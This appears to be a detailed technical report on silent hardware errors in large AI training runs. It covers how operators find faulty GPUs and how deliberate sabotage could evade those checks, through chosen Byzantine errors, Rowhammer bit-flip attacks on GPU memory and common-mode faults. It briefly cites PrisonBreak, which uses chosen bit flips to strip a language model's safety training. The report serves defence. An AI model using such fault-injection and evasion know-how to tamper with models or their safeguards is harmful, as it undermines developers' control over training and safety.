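The table assumes that the operator eventually detects the fault. If an operator learned in week ten that a GPU had been making errors since week six, going back to a clean checkpoint would mean repeating four weeks of work. That would be worthwhile only if the errors had damaged the model, and measuring the damage would require comparing the model with one from a healthy run.

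### Could a model get worse without anyone noticing?

The largest set of experiments suggests that this is possible but uncommon. For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers at the University of Rochester and Nvidia trained small language models 7,664 times, with one faulty GPU among 16. They took the error patterns from simulations of permanent faults in Nvidia's H100. They counted a model as changed if its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, differed by more than 1% from that of a healthy run. Healthy runs varied by up to 1%.

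Depending on the number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with no measurable change, and most of the rest crashed. Among runs of the smaller, 124-million-parameter model, 11.0% finished with a different perplexity in the older 16-bit format, 6.3% in bfloat16 and 0.5% in an 8-bit format. Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer made no measurable difference in any format. When a fault struck in every step, the median perplexity in the older 16-bit format was still normal, at 28.6, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more.

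In some damaged runs, the loss settled above its normal level without a spike or a NaN, a pattern the researchers call silent degradation. In others, the loss looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of the healthy run, which they call gradual drift.

The most worrying result came from tests of a 355-million-parameter model on a reading task and on sentences that require working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose perplexity was close to normal still scored lower on both than the fault-free models.

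This is the best public evidence for an unnoticed loss of quality, but it is weak. Small differences in test scores can arise by chance. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a new random ordering of the data changed a healthy model's score on one task by 2.5 percentage points. The models were also hundreds to thousands of times smaller than today's large ones, and the experiment used only 16 GPUs, which dilute an error far less than thousands do.

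Ma and colleagues trained a much larger model entirely on faulty hardware and found almost no effect on the loss. Damage to a model's abilities does not always show in the loss, however, and their pretraining runs were too short to produce a capable model. They did test the abilities of their fine-tuned models, and nearly all of these did as well as models fine-tuned on healthy hardware.

On this evidence, an accidental error usually either leaves no trace or causes a visible spike or crash. A lasting, unnoticed loss of quality seems to require a fault that occurs often and produces errors too small to set off an alarm. Such faults exist, since some defective GPUs err on every run of a workload. The odds that apply to accidents might not apply to an attacker who could choose the errors.

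Nobody has published an experiment that measures this kind of loss at frontier scale. It would require training the same large model twice, once on healthy hardware and once with known faults, and comparing what the two can do. An operator who trains a large model once has no fault-free run to compare it with, so a model that comes out 1% worse than it should have been looks like an ordinary result.

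## How operators find the chip that computes wrongly

To find a GPU that makes silent errors, operators have to check its arithmetic. They test chips before a training run starts, and during the run they check selected results or repeat whole steps.

### Stress tests before and between runs

A stress test makes a chip repeat demanding calculations with known answers. Manufacturers run such tests at the factory, and data-centre operators run their own before putting a machine into use. The AI company Poolside, for example, stress-tests every server before letting it join a job, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

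Most of the defective GPUs that ByteDance has studied passed such tests. Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of test on GPUs with confirmed faults. A common tool that runs heavy matrix multiplication found 20% of them, hardware diagnostic software found 30%, and a program that searches for the inputs most likely to expose a fault found 37.5%. The manufacturer's diagnostics missed six of the eight faulty machines in Lei and colleagues' study. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 faulty machines at ByteDance that had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

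These figures probably overstate how often stress tests miss faulty chips in new hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that the manufacturer's diagnostics find about 70% of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier screening. Their eight machines had passed strict tests before entering service, so faults that were easy to detect had already been screened out.

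A test can also miss a faulty GPU because the fault doesn't occur during the test. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one defective GPU, and only one run went wrong. If each run has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, an operator would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Some faults occur only with particular input numbers, which the test may not include.

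*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how engineers at the AI company Adept started an identical training job on every server and waited for one to give a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds. In their experience, errors usually appear that quickly and almost never after 10,000 seconds, just under three hours. But this experience covers only the faults they found, and the test would have missed a GPU that fails once in several days.

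Because chips also go bad in service, Meta tests its machines throughout their working lives. One program runs during maintenance and tests every machine once every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that starts to fail between tests stays in use for three to four weeks on average before its next one. A second program runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work and covers all the machines within days. A third runs no tests and instead looks for patterns in software errors that point to one processor core. Meta reports that this method outperforms the other two by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues tried it on GPU faults, it found only 17.5% of them, and they write that by the time a GPU's logs look abnormal, it is already too late.

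Tests take up machine time and can cause problems themselves. Nvidia's diagnostic suite takes more than eight hours to identify a single faulty GPU, according to Lei and colleagues. ByteDance once traced a slowdown in a training job to the suite, which had accidentally cancelled a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock speed.

### Making a training run repeatable

Instead of running a prepared test, an operator can repeat part of the real training run and check whether the results match. This method, called deterministic replay, works only if healthy chips give bit-for-bit identical results, which they normally don't.

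The main reason is that a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds this to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The machine is working correctly in both cases.

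Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. The order of addition can change the last bits of the total even for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A GPU adds many numbers at once, in an order that depends on which threads finish first, as *DASH* (2026) explains for the attention operation. The order can also change if a network card fails, because the communication software may then combine the gradients along a different route.

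To make a run repeatable, ByteDance's engineers fix these choices in advance:

- They record the starting values of the random number generators, so that a repeated run shuffles its data in the same way.
- They turn off the software that picks the fastest version of each routine, because different versions may add in different orders.
- They rewrite routines in which threads race to add to the same total, so that timing no longer affects the result.
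- They lock the pattern of communication between GPUs, even if the state of the network changes.

Zheng and colleagues found that these measures changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Other teams may see a larger slowdown, which Elsen and colleagues say can range from negligible to large depending on the hardware and software. In *DASH*, a better schedule made the repeatable version of attention's backward pass up to 1.28 times faster, so the earlier repeatable version was much slower than it needed to be.

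An engineer can't simply rerun a suspicious job on a smaller test cluster, because changing the number of GPUs can change the loss more than a defective GPU does. Zheng and colleagues found this when they ran the same job on 64 and on 128 healthy GPUs. A useful replay has to divide each copy of the model among its GPUs exactly as the original job did.

### Repeating suspicious steps at once

Google already used deterministic replay for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) also describes spare machines that can take over quickly and scanners that test idle machines. Finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, and the team then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

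Two generations later, Google automated the process. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the software immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums, short fingerprints of the data, from each chip to find where the results first differ. Within a few minutes, this identifies a chip that has started to make errors.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one in 6,700 of all steps. At the same rates, a run of 230,000 steps would have about 575 repeated steps and 35 real errors. There were almost 16 false alarms for each real error, but a false alarm wastes little more than one repeated step.

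Operators repeat a step only if it looks suspicious, and many corrupted steps don't. Xia and colleagues tested one such detector, which recomputes a small part of the attention operation, applies a numerical limit elsewhere, and requests a repeat if either check fails. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. When the researchers injected faults into the forward pass, it caught 71% of them in one small model and 63% in another. It caught 41–43% of faults that corrupted ten values and 78–86% of those that corrupted 100,000.

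False alarms also become more frequent as GPUs are added if each GPU checks its own gradients independently. On 100,000 GPUs, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per GPU per step would trigger a repeat of about one step in ten. Altenbernd and Wiesner suggest running the check after the GPUs have averaged their gradients, because every GPU then has the same numbers and gets the same result.

Meta describes a method in which separate "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, and training halts if their results differ from the originals. These checks run even when the metrics look normal. If the shadow machines repeated 1% of steps, a fault that occurred in every step would be detected after about 100 steps on average. The method needs extra machines, more data movement and substantial changes to the training software.

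### SDCHunter's search in two phases

An operator who knows that a step went wrong still has to find which of 10,000 GPUs was responsible. ByteDance's earlier method grouped the machines in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and replayed the same work on each row and each column. The faulty machine was the one in both a failing row and a failing column. This took a lot of machine time and worked only if the fault recurred in both sets of replays.

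Zheng and colleagues replaced it with SDCHunter, which starts when a job crashes unexpectedly or its loss behaves strangely. If the job trains 64 copies of the model, SDCHunter first divides them into two groups of 32 and gives both groups the same text, so each copy has a twin that should produce identical numbers. It then computes a fingerprint of the data that each stage of the model passes to the next and compares the twins' fingerprints. If a pair disagrees, a third replay on spare machines shows which twin is wrong.

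The operator can then remove that copy's machines and restart from a clean checkpoint. The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the training job resumes within an hour.

Unlike the first phase, the second does not hold up training, and it takes less than another hour. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the problematic step while the software records a fingerprint of every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies both the faulty GPU and the operation it got wrong.

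The team uses two phases because detailed checks are so slow:

| Where the software takes fingerprints | Extra running time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, roughly, the operation |
| After every operation | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU and the exact operation |

At the most detailed level of recording, replaying an hour of training takes almost eight hours. Detailed recording can also hide the fault. When the researchers added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations. Invalid values also appeared that the original run hadn't produced.

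SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance by the time the researchers submitted their paper. In a test on real faults, it identified every confirmed case, but the test couldn't include GPUs with unconfirmed faults. It caught 91% of artificially injected faults, on average three steps after the error occurred, while watching the loss caught 16%.

A short replay often misses rare faults. If a fault occurs in one step out of 1,000, a replay of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of reproducing it. For GPUs with rare faults, ByteDance saves the workload that raised the alarm and repeats it many times offline.

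### Comparing the copies' parameters

Poolside's software periodically computes a fingerprint of the parameters in each copy of the model and checks that the fingerprints match, even without an alarm. During one run, Poolside identified a machine whose errors had pushed the gradient norm to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers inside those models were smaller.

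The check adds little overhead, since the machines exchange only a few bytes. But it misses any error made before the GPUs average their gradients, because that error affects every copy of the parameters equally. Elsen and colleagues add that the check is impossible if the run spreads a single copy of the parameters across all its machines, because there is no second copy to compare.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

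To catch errors before the averaging, software can use an identity from matrix algebra. Let A and B be two matrices that a GPU multiplies, and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side reaches the same totals by a much shorter calculation.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. By the other route, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column gives

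1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty circuit returns 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 42, which doesn't match 41. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes a million.

Rounding makes this harder in practice. Bfloat16 keeps so few digits that it can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Suppose the correct values in one row of a product are 301, 305, 309 and 313, which add up to 1,228. A healthy chip stores them as 300, 304, 308 and 312, which add up to 1,224. The check is off by 4 although nothing went wrong, so it can't distinguish a real error of that size from rounding. Real matrices have thousands of values per row, and the rounding errors accumulate.

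A GPU's matrix circuits multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits, and round to 16 bits only at the end. Lei and colleagues wrote software that computes the checksum from the 32-bit totals, before the final rounding. In tests with injected errors, this version caught nearly all errors about as large as its own rounding noise. A checksum computed from the 16-bit results did as well only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger, and that 16-bit version never located a real fault during the deployment.

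### AEGIS: a quick check first, proof later

AEGIS, the ByteDance system that measured the natural rate of silent errors, uses this checksum together with two other checks. One applies to attention. In the backward pass, the GPU multiplies an incoming gradient dO by the transposed table of attention weights P to get dV = PᵀdO. Each row of P adds up to 1, because the weights are shares of a word's attention, so P**1** = **1**. Adding up the columns of dV then gives

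**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

The column totals must therefore be the same before and after the multiplication, and an error in the weights would usually break the match.

AEGIS's other check uses computations that the GPU already does twice. Many training programs discard intermediate results in the forward pass to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS keeps a fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. In a repeatable run, any difference is an error. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents in production, and the checksums and related warnings found the other six.

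A checksum mismatch may be only rounding noise, so AEGIS doesn't report a fault immediately. It saves the few numbers needed to repeat the suspect part of the calculation and continues training. Later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, AEGIS repeats that part, compares the results bit by bit, and reports a fault only if this check confirms it. If suspicious results become frequent, the software temporarily raises the alarm threshold so that the repeats don't pile up.

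Checking every matrix multiplication with checksums slowed training by 2.35% on average. ByteDance reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production by checking only a sample. Sampling will miss some errors, but a GPU with a lasting fault has many chances to make an error in a multiplication that the software checks.

The 15 incidents without a visible failure would probably not have triggered SDCHunter, which runs only after an alarm. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, which suggests that removing faulty GPUs helps, but the numbers are small. If the incidents were independent and equally likely in both halves, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

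Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of the eight known faulty machines. AEGIS caught all eight, but only by combining its methods. It still missed one faulty GPU in production.

AEGIS also issues warnings that it doesn't confirm. After each step, it compares the size of the checksum mismatches on GPUs that do the same job for different copies of the model, and warns if one GPU's mismatch is far outside the usual range, for example a million times larger. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from the one GPU whose suspected fault no test could reproduce. Three more came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and were probably false alarms.

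These methods work around hardware that doesn't check its own arithmetic. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek argued that manufacturers should build in checks beyond ECC, such as checksums or redundant calculation, and supply diagnostic tools with the hardware so that customers can test for silent corruption throughout a machine's life. Nvidia has also worked on the problem, although the abstract of one of its engineering talks, published by @Scale, describes the effect of these errors on large-scale training as "poorly understood".

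### Bad chips that look like bugs, and bugs that look like bad chips

An engineer who sees a strange result has to decide whether to investigate the hardware or the software, and the wrong choice can waste weeks.

Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance job that crashed with a message about mismatched sizes. Engineers spent 14 days on it. The cause was a chip that got a single bit wrong and sent a token to the wrong group of specialised sub-networks. The job crashed about 30 operations later, in a seemingly unrelated part of the program. The team's tool, OpGuard, compares a suspect run with a reference run and marks the first operation where they differ by even one bit. With OpGuard, finding the cause took half an hour, mostly spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

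OpenAI's engineers made a similar mistake with a data service behind ChatGPT. Bronson (2026) recounts in *Core dump epidemiology* that they ruled out hardware early because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They later classified a year of crash records automatically and found two unrelated problems. One group of crashes came from a single server whose CPU computed wrongly, and the other from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. While they believed there was only one problem, evidence about each fault had seemed to rule out the correct explanation of the other.

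Several weeks of stress tests on the bad server never reproduced its fault, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took it out of service. The engineers traced the crashes to the server by comparing all of them, after a close study of a few had not revealed the cause. An operator who suspected sabotage would need the same kind of complete record.

Software bugs can also look like faulty hardware. In another case from ByteDance, an alarm about the gradient norm went off after more than 3,000 steps of a run on about 1,000 GPUs. The engineers spent five days switching settings and replacing routines without success. The cause was a race condition in a PyTorch routine, meaning that the result depended on which thread finished first. It changed only a few numbers, and the symptoms appeared at different steps when the team repeated the run.

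When the loss spiked at different steps in repeated runs from the same checkpoint, ByteDance's engineers took the irregularity as a sign of a bad GPU. They were right that time, but the race condition shows that the sign isn't reliable.

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI encountered a rare bug of this sort in torch.sum, a PyTorch function that adds up numbers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug led to silent errors that took extensive work to isolate. It first looked like several unrelated faults, and hardware was among the suspected causes. A bug that occurs once in a great many calculations may never appear in a small test but can repeatedly interrupt a very large run.

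Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a drop in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The bugs affected the servers that answer users, not a training run. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An update also triggered a dormant bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic doesn't seem to have blamed the chips, but a defective chip could also make some servers give occasional wrong answers. Anthropic runs the service on three hardware platforms, which commentators cited by InfoQ (2025) saw as a difficulty in itself.

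The tools that look for bad chips also catch software bugs. AEGIS flagged training software that had written data outside its allotted memory. Poolside's fingerprints revealed that its checkpointing code had left some settings in one copy of the model in a more precise number format than in the other copies. A mismatch therefore shows only that two computations differed, and someone still has to find the cause.

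### What the checks take for granted

Comparing chips works only if enough of them are healthy. SDCHunter assumes that at least one replayed copy is correct. If every copy gave the same wrong answer, SDCHunter would find no difference, and engineers would have to use machines known to be good and the manufacturer's tests. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs at ByteDance are rare and fail independently, but that observation covers only accidental defects.

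Majority votes can mislead even when only one part is broken. Elsen and colleagues once found that a third of their machines had one fingerprint and the rest had another, and they couldn't tell which was correct. So many machines could hardly have made the same error independently. The engineers traced the pattern to the last stage of the gradient exchange, in which each machine passes finished totals to the next one around a ring. If one transfer corrupts a number, every later machine in the ring receives the corrupted version. In a ring of nine machines, an error in the first transfer would leave eight with the same wrong number, and a majority vote would remove the only machine with the right one.

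AEGIS avoids this problem because it adds no communication between GPUs, but it appears to rely on each GPU to check its own work. All the faults it found were intermittent, so a repeated calculation could give a different answer. A GPU that made the same mistake both times would pass the comparison of the forward and backward results, and could also pass the repeat that follows a checksum alarm. Google's mercurial core made consistent errors of this kind and decrypted its own faulty encryption without a visible error.

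An operator can reduce this dependence by computing the reference result on different hardware. Ordinary repeatable training is guaranteed to give identical results only on the same machine with the same software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run whose steps give bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia GPUs, two kinds of ordinary CPU and Apple's chips, so anyone can recompute a step on a machine from another manufacturer. A defect shared by all the GPUs in a cluster would then show up as a mismatch, if the checking software was sound and the fault occurred in a step that someone checked.

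## How deliberate faults could differ from accidental ones

Operators built the defences described so far against accidental faults, and the evidence that they work comes from accidental faults too. The size of an accidental error is random, so most errors are either harmless or large enough to cause a visible spike. The location is also random, and it is rarely the most sensitive place. Chips usually go bad one at a time, so a faulty chip gives different answers from its neighbours. A saboteur might be able to choose the error, choose the target, or put the same fault in every machine.

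### Choosing the error

A machine with a Byzantine fault may return any result, including one chosen to do harm. The name comes from a 1982 paper that compared unreliable computers to generals of the Byzantine army, some of whom were traitors sending false messages. The idea is useful for studying sabotage because it applies however the error arose.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea of Byzantine faults to training. In its model, a central computer combines gradients from n workers, up to f of which are Byzantine. In a large run, a worker would correspond to one copy of the model. A healthy worker's gradient is right on average but varies, because each worker reads different text. Byzantine workers can send anything and can cooperate, and they know what every other worker sent and how the central computer will combine the gradients.

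The team proved that plain averaging can't tolerate even one such worker, because whoever controls one term of an average can bring it to any value. Suppose three copies compute 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one entry of the gradient and the fourth sends −43. The average is −10, and every copy then moves that parameter the wrong way. The proof covers any rule that multiplies each worker's gradient by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

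Dilution therefore protects a run less than it seems to, because averaging divides an error by N but doesn't limit how large the error can be. The proof describes a worst case, though, since a tampered chip would rarely know what thousands of other chips had computed. With 512 copies, the tampered one would also have to send about −5,600 to produce the same average, and any check on the size of the gradient would catch that.

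Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain average, known as robust averaging. Blanchard and colleagues called theirs Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. For each worker i, Krum takes the n − f − 2 gradients closest to that worker's gradient V_i and adds up the squared distances to them:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to the others, leaving out the most distant ones because several bad workers could otherwise shift the centre of the whole group. A wild gradient lies far from the healthy ones, so it gets a high score. Krum then uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

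Krum's guarantee holds only when 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of gradient copies and f is the number of bad ones. It therefore tolerates up to 254 bad copies out of 512, but only four out of 12, the number of replicas in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs. A single bad chip can spoil the gradient of its whole replica.

Krum compares every pair of gradients, so with 512 copies it does roughly 512 times as much arithmetic as plain averaging. At each step it uses one copy's gradient and discards the rest, although the paper describes a way to repeat the selection and use more of them. Its guarantee holds only if the gradients aren't too noisy. By the paper's formula, with 512 copies and one bad one, the noise in each copy's gradient must be less than about 1/32 of the true gradient's size. A copy that reads only a few passages per step would probably be noisier than that.

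Other rules have different drawbacks. The method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the gradients in groups, then takes the geometric median of the group averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. One bad copy can spoil only its own group, but a central machine has to do extra computation to find the median. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) cites a method that reduces each gradient entry to its sign and takes a vote across the copies. A bad copy then has one vote per entry, whatever number it computes, but the method discards the size of the gradient.

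Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the cost in extra training steps. If f of m machines are Byzantine, their method needs about

1 + f²/m

times as many steps as ordinary training with no bad machines, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. With 512 copies, one bad copy adds 0.2%, while 23 bad copies double the number of steps. The team also proved that no method can do much better. The result applies to convex problems, in which any route downhill leads to the best solution, and training a neural network isn't one of them.

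All these rules need most of the copies to be healthy. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) gives the limit as n > 2f, where n is the number of copies and f is the number of faulty ones. Beyond that limit, the rules offer no guarantee. They also accept or reject a gradient by how closely it resembles the others. Healthy copies produce different gradients because they read different text, so a rule that accepts all of them will accept some wrong gradients too. Researchers have evaded several such rules in experiments.

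Small errors can also add up faster if someone has chosen them. If T errors of size e point in random directions, their sum is typically about e√T, while T errors in the same direction add up to eT. Over 230,000 steps, the same-direction total is about 480 times larger. Training would probably correct part of the damage, since the chips compute each later gradient from the altered parameters, but nobody has measured how much in a large run. Even if random errors of a given size were harmless, an operator can't assume that chosen errors of the same size would be.

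Replay and checksums avoid this difficulty because they test whether a result is correct, so a wrong result fails even if it looks plausible. However, a checksum can miss errors smaller than the rounding noise.

Operators mostly use replay after something has gone visibly wrong, however, and a chosen error might cause no visible trouble. To catch it, the operator has to repeat some of the work at random, as Meta's shadow machines do. If other machines repeat a random share p of each copy's steps, an error that affects k of those steps escapes with probability

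(1 − p)^k

| Steps with an error | Chance of escaping if machines repeat 1% of steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If software reruns randomly chosen training steps on a second machine, a saboteur has to either do the damage in a few steps, which requires large errors, or spread it over many steps, where the checks will probably find it. The fault doesn't have to recur during the rerun, because the software compares the second machine's result with the one the training run used. Zheng and colleagues found that making a run repeatable hardly slowed training at ByteDance, so the main overhead is about 1% more computing.

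Such checks are only as good as the second machine, and they reveal that a chip was wrong, not why.

### Choosing the target

The same physical fault can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another, and an attacker may be able to choose the place. The clearest demonstration uses Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. These chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit flips. An ordinary program can cause this without permission to access the data it damages, so an attacker doesn't have to tamper with the hardware.

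Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They flipped single bits in the 16-bit weights (parameters) of five already trained image-recognition models.

| Model | Accuracy before | After flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight | After flipping a fraction bit of one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
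| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The models sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than random guessing. In this number format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, enough to swamp the rest of the calculation. A random flip would hit that bit about one time in 16. The figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

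Random-fault experiments can understate the damage a deliberate fault could do, because their typical result is mild. Someone who could choose the fault would aim for the rare severe outcomes, such as the worst 5% of runs in the *LLM-PRISM* experiments.

The GPUHammer attack required unusual conditions. The attacker's program had to share a GPU with the victim's model, and error correction had to be off. The attack worked on an A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and other chips for large training runs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, or on a laptop card with GDDR6.

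A failed attack doesn't prove that HBM is safe. The A100 has error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips. Lin and colleagues also cite tests that used special laboratory equipment to flip bits in HBM2, an older version.

Researchers have since made the attack much stronger on GDDR6 cards. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in 2026. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 A6000 cards of the same generation as the first card attacked, and on none of eight cards from the next generation. Cards of the same model ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. With one well-placed flip, an ordinary program could gain access to all the host computer's memory, which would let an attacker change anything on the machine.

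Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two more attacks from the same year, GeForge and GPUBreach. GeForge does largely the same thing as GDDRHammer. Both work only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which came from the group behind GPUHammer.

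*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction, which Nvidia had recommended as the main protection, isn't enough. The error-correcting code on these cards repairs one wrong bit in each 16 bytes of data and detects two, but three can go undetected. On an A6000 with the code switched on, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent error, which was enough to take over the host computer.

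For a defender, the 94 detected errors matter almost as much as the silent one. They occurred about once an hour, and each disabled the GPU until someone reset it. An operator who looked into repeated memory errors on the same card would have had plenty of warning. The attack worked on four models of workstation card but caused no bit flips on several others, including the A30, which has HBM2.

According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for researchers, Nvidia advised operators after GPUThor to switch on error correction and memory isolation, use data-centre products where security matters most, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone won't fix the problem. A laboratory that trains on its own HBM machines and doesn't let outsiders run programs on them is already much less exposed than a cloud provider renting out shared GDDR6 cards.

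The results for stored weights also don't carry over directly to weights in training. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so a flipped bit affects every answer until someone reloads the model from the original file. The operator can detect the change exactly by comparing a fingerprint of the weights in memory with that of the file.

The weights change at every training step, so there is no original file to compare them with. If a bit flip alters one copy's parameters, comparing fingerprints across the copies catches it. A weight 65,536 times too large would probably also make that copy's loss jump at once. As with accidental errors, the greater danger is that the corruption gets saved in a checkpoint.

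A targeted fault can change a model's behavior without ruining its accuracy. Lin and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, a 2025 attack that used at most 25 chosen bit flips to make language models ignore their safety training. An ordinary capability test might not reveal such a change, but a fingerprint of the stored weights would.

### When every chip makes the same mistake

Most methods for finding a bad chip look for one whose results differ from the others'. If all the chips have the same fault, which engineers call a common-mode fault, they all produce the same wrong answer. Replaying a step on another machine then reproduces the error, every copy of the parameters has the same fingerprint, and robust averaging has no healthy majority to rely on.

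Such a fault can arise by accident. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) on several computers. When he began using a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor as well, his results became inconsistent. He spent months ruling out his own program and other parts of the machine before he blamed the processor.

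Because Intel left five entries out of a table that the Pentium used for division, the chip calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Every chip of that design had the same flaw, so repeating the division on a second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer, while an older Intel 486 gave the right one.

By then Intel had been selling Pentiums for about a year and a half. It estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, but it eventually replaced chips on request and took a $475 million charge.

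Intel estimated that the Pentium's flaw would produce one wrong result in about nine billion random divisions. A modern training chip can perform several hundred trillion multiplications a second, so an equally rare mistake in multiplication would occur tens of thousands of times a second. A GPU could also quickly multiply all 4.3 billion possible pairs of 16-bit numbers. Checking the products against trusted answers would expose a mistake like the Pentium's, but not one that depends on temperature, load or earlier calculations.

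The best-documented deliberate case is fast16, malware whose core components date from 2005. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), an analysis by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes how the malware tampered with precision calculation software to change its results, on computers whose processors were sound. It also spread to other machines on the same network, so that a whole site would get equivalent wrong results.

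SentinelLABS identified three likely targets, all engineering or simulation programs, but couldn't tell what the sabotage was for. Researchers at the security company Symantec have since worked this out, as Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Fast16 interfered with at least two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and only when they were simulating high-explosive detonations. As the simulated uranium core approached the point where a nuclear chain reaction would begin, the malware replaced the real figures with lower ones, so that a working design looked like a failure.

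David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, told Zetter that the target was almost certainly Iran. He thinks lowering the values by 1–5% would have been enough to mislead the engineers without looking unusual. They would probably have changed their calculations or the amount of explosive and kept getting bad results. Albright also believes that Iran's programme had by then given up physical tests and relied on simulations. If so, the engineers had no real explosion to compare the numbers with.

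SentinelLABS writes that checking the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. A second computer on the same network was not separate enough, because the malware was likely to be there too. Similarly, in the Pentium case, even a computer on another continent was no use as a check if it had the same processor.

A training run differs from those simulations because developers can test the finished model. But they may run the test on the same chips. They may also compare the result with predictions from smaller models trained on those chips, so if a fault had weakened all the models, the result would look normal.

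### Checks that don't share the fault

A checksum doesn't compare one chip's result with another's, so its totals would disagree even if every GPU in the cluster returned the same wrong product. However, it covers only matrix multiplication, and the suspect chip computes both the product and the check.

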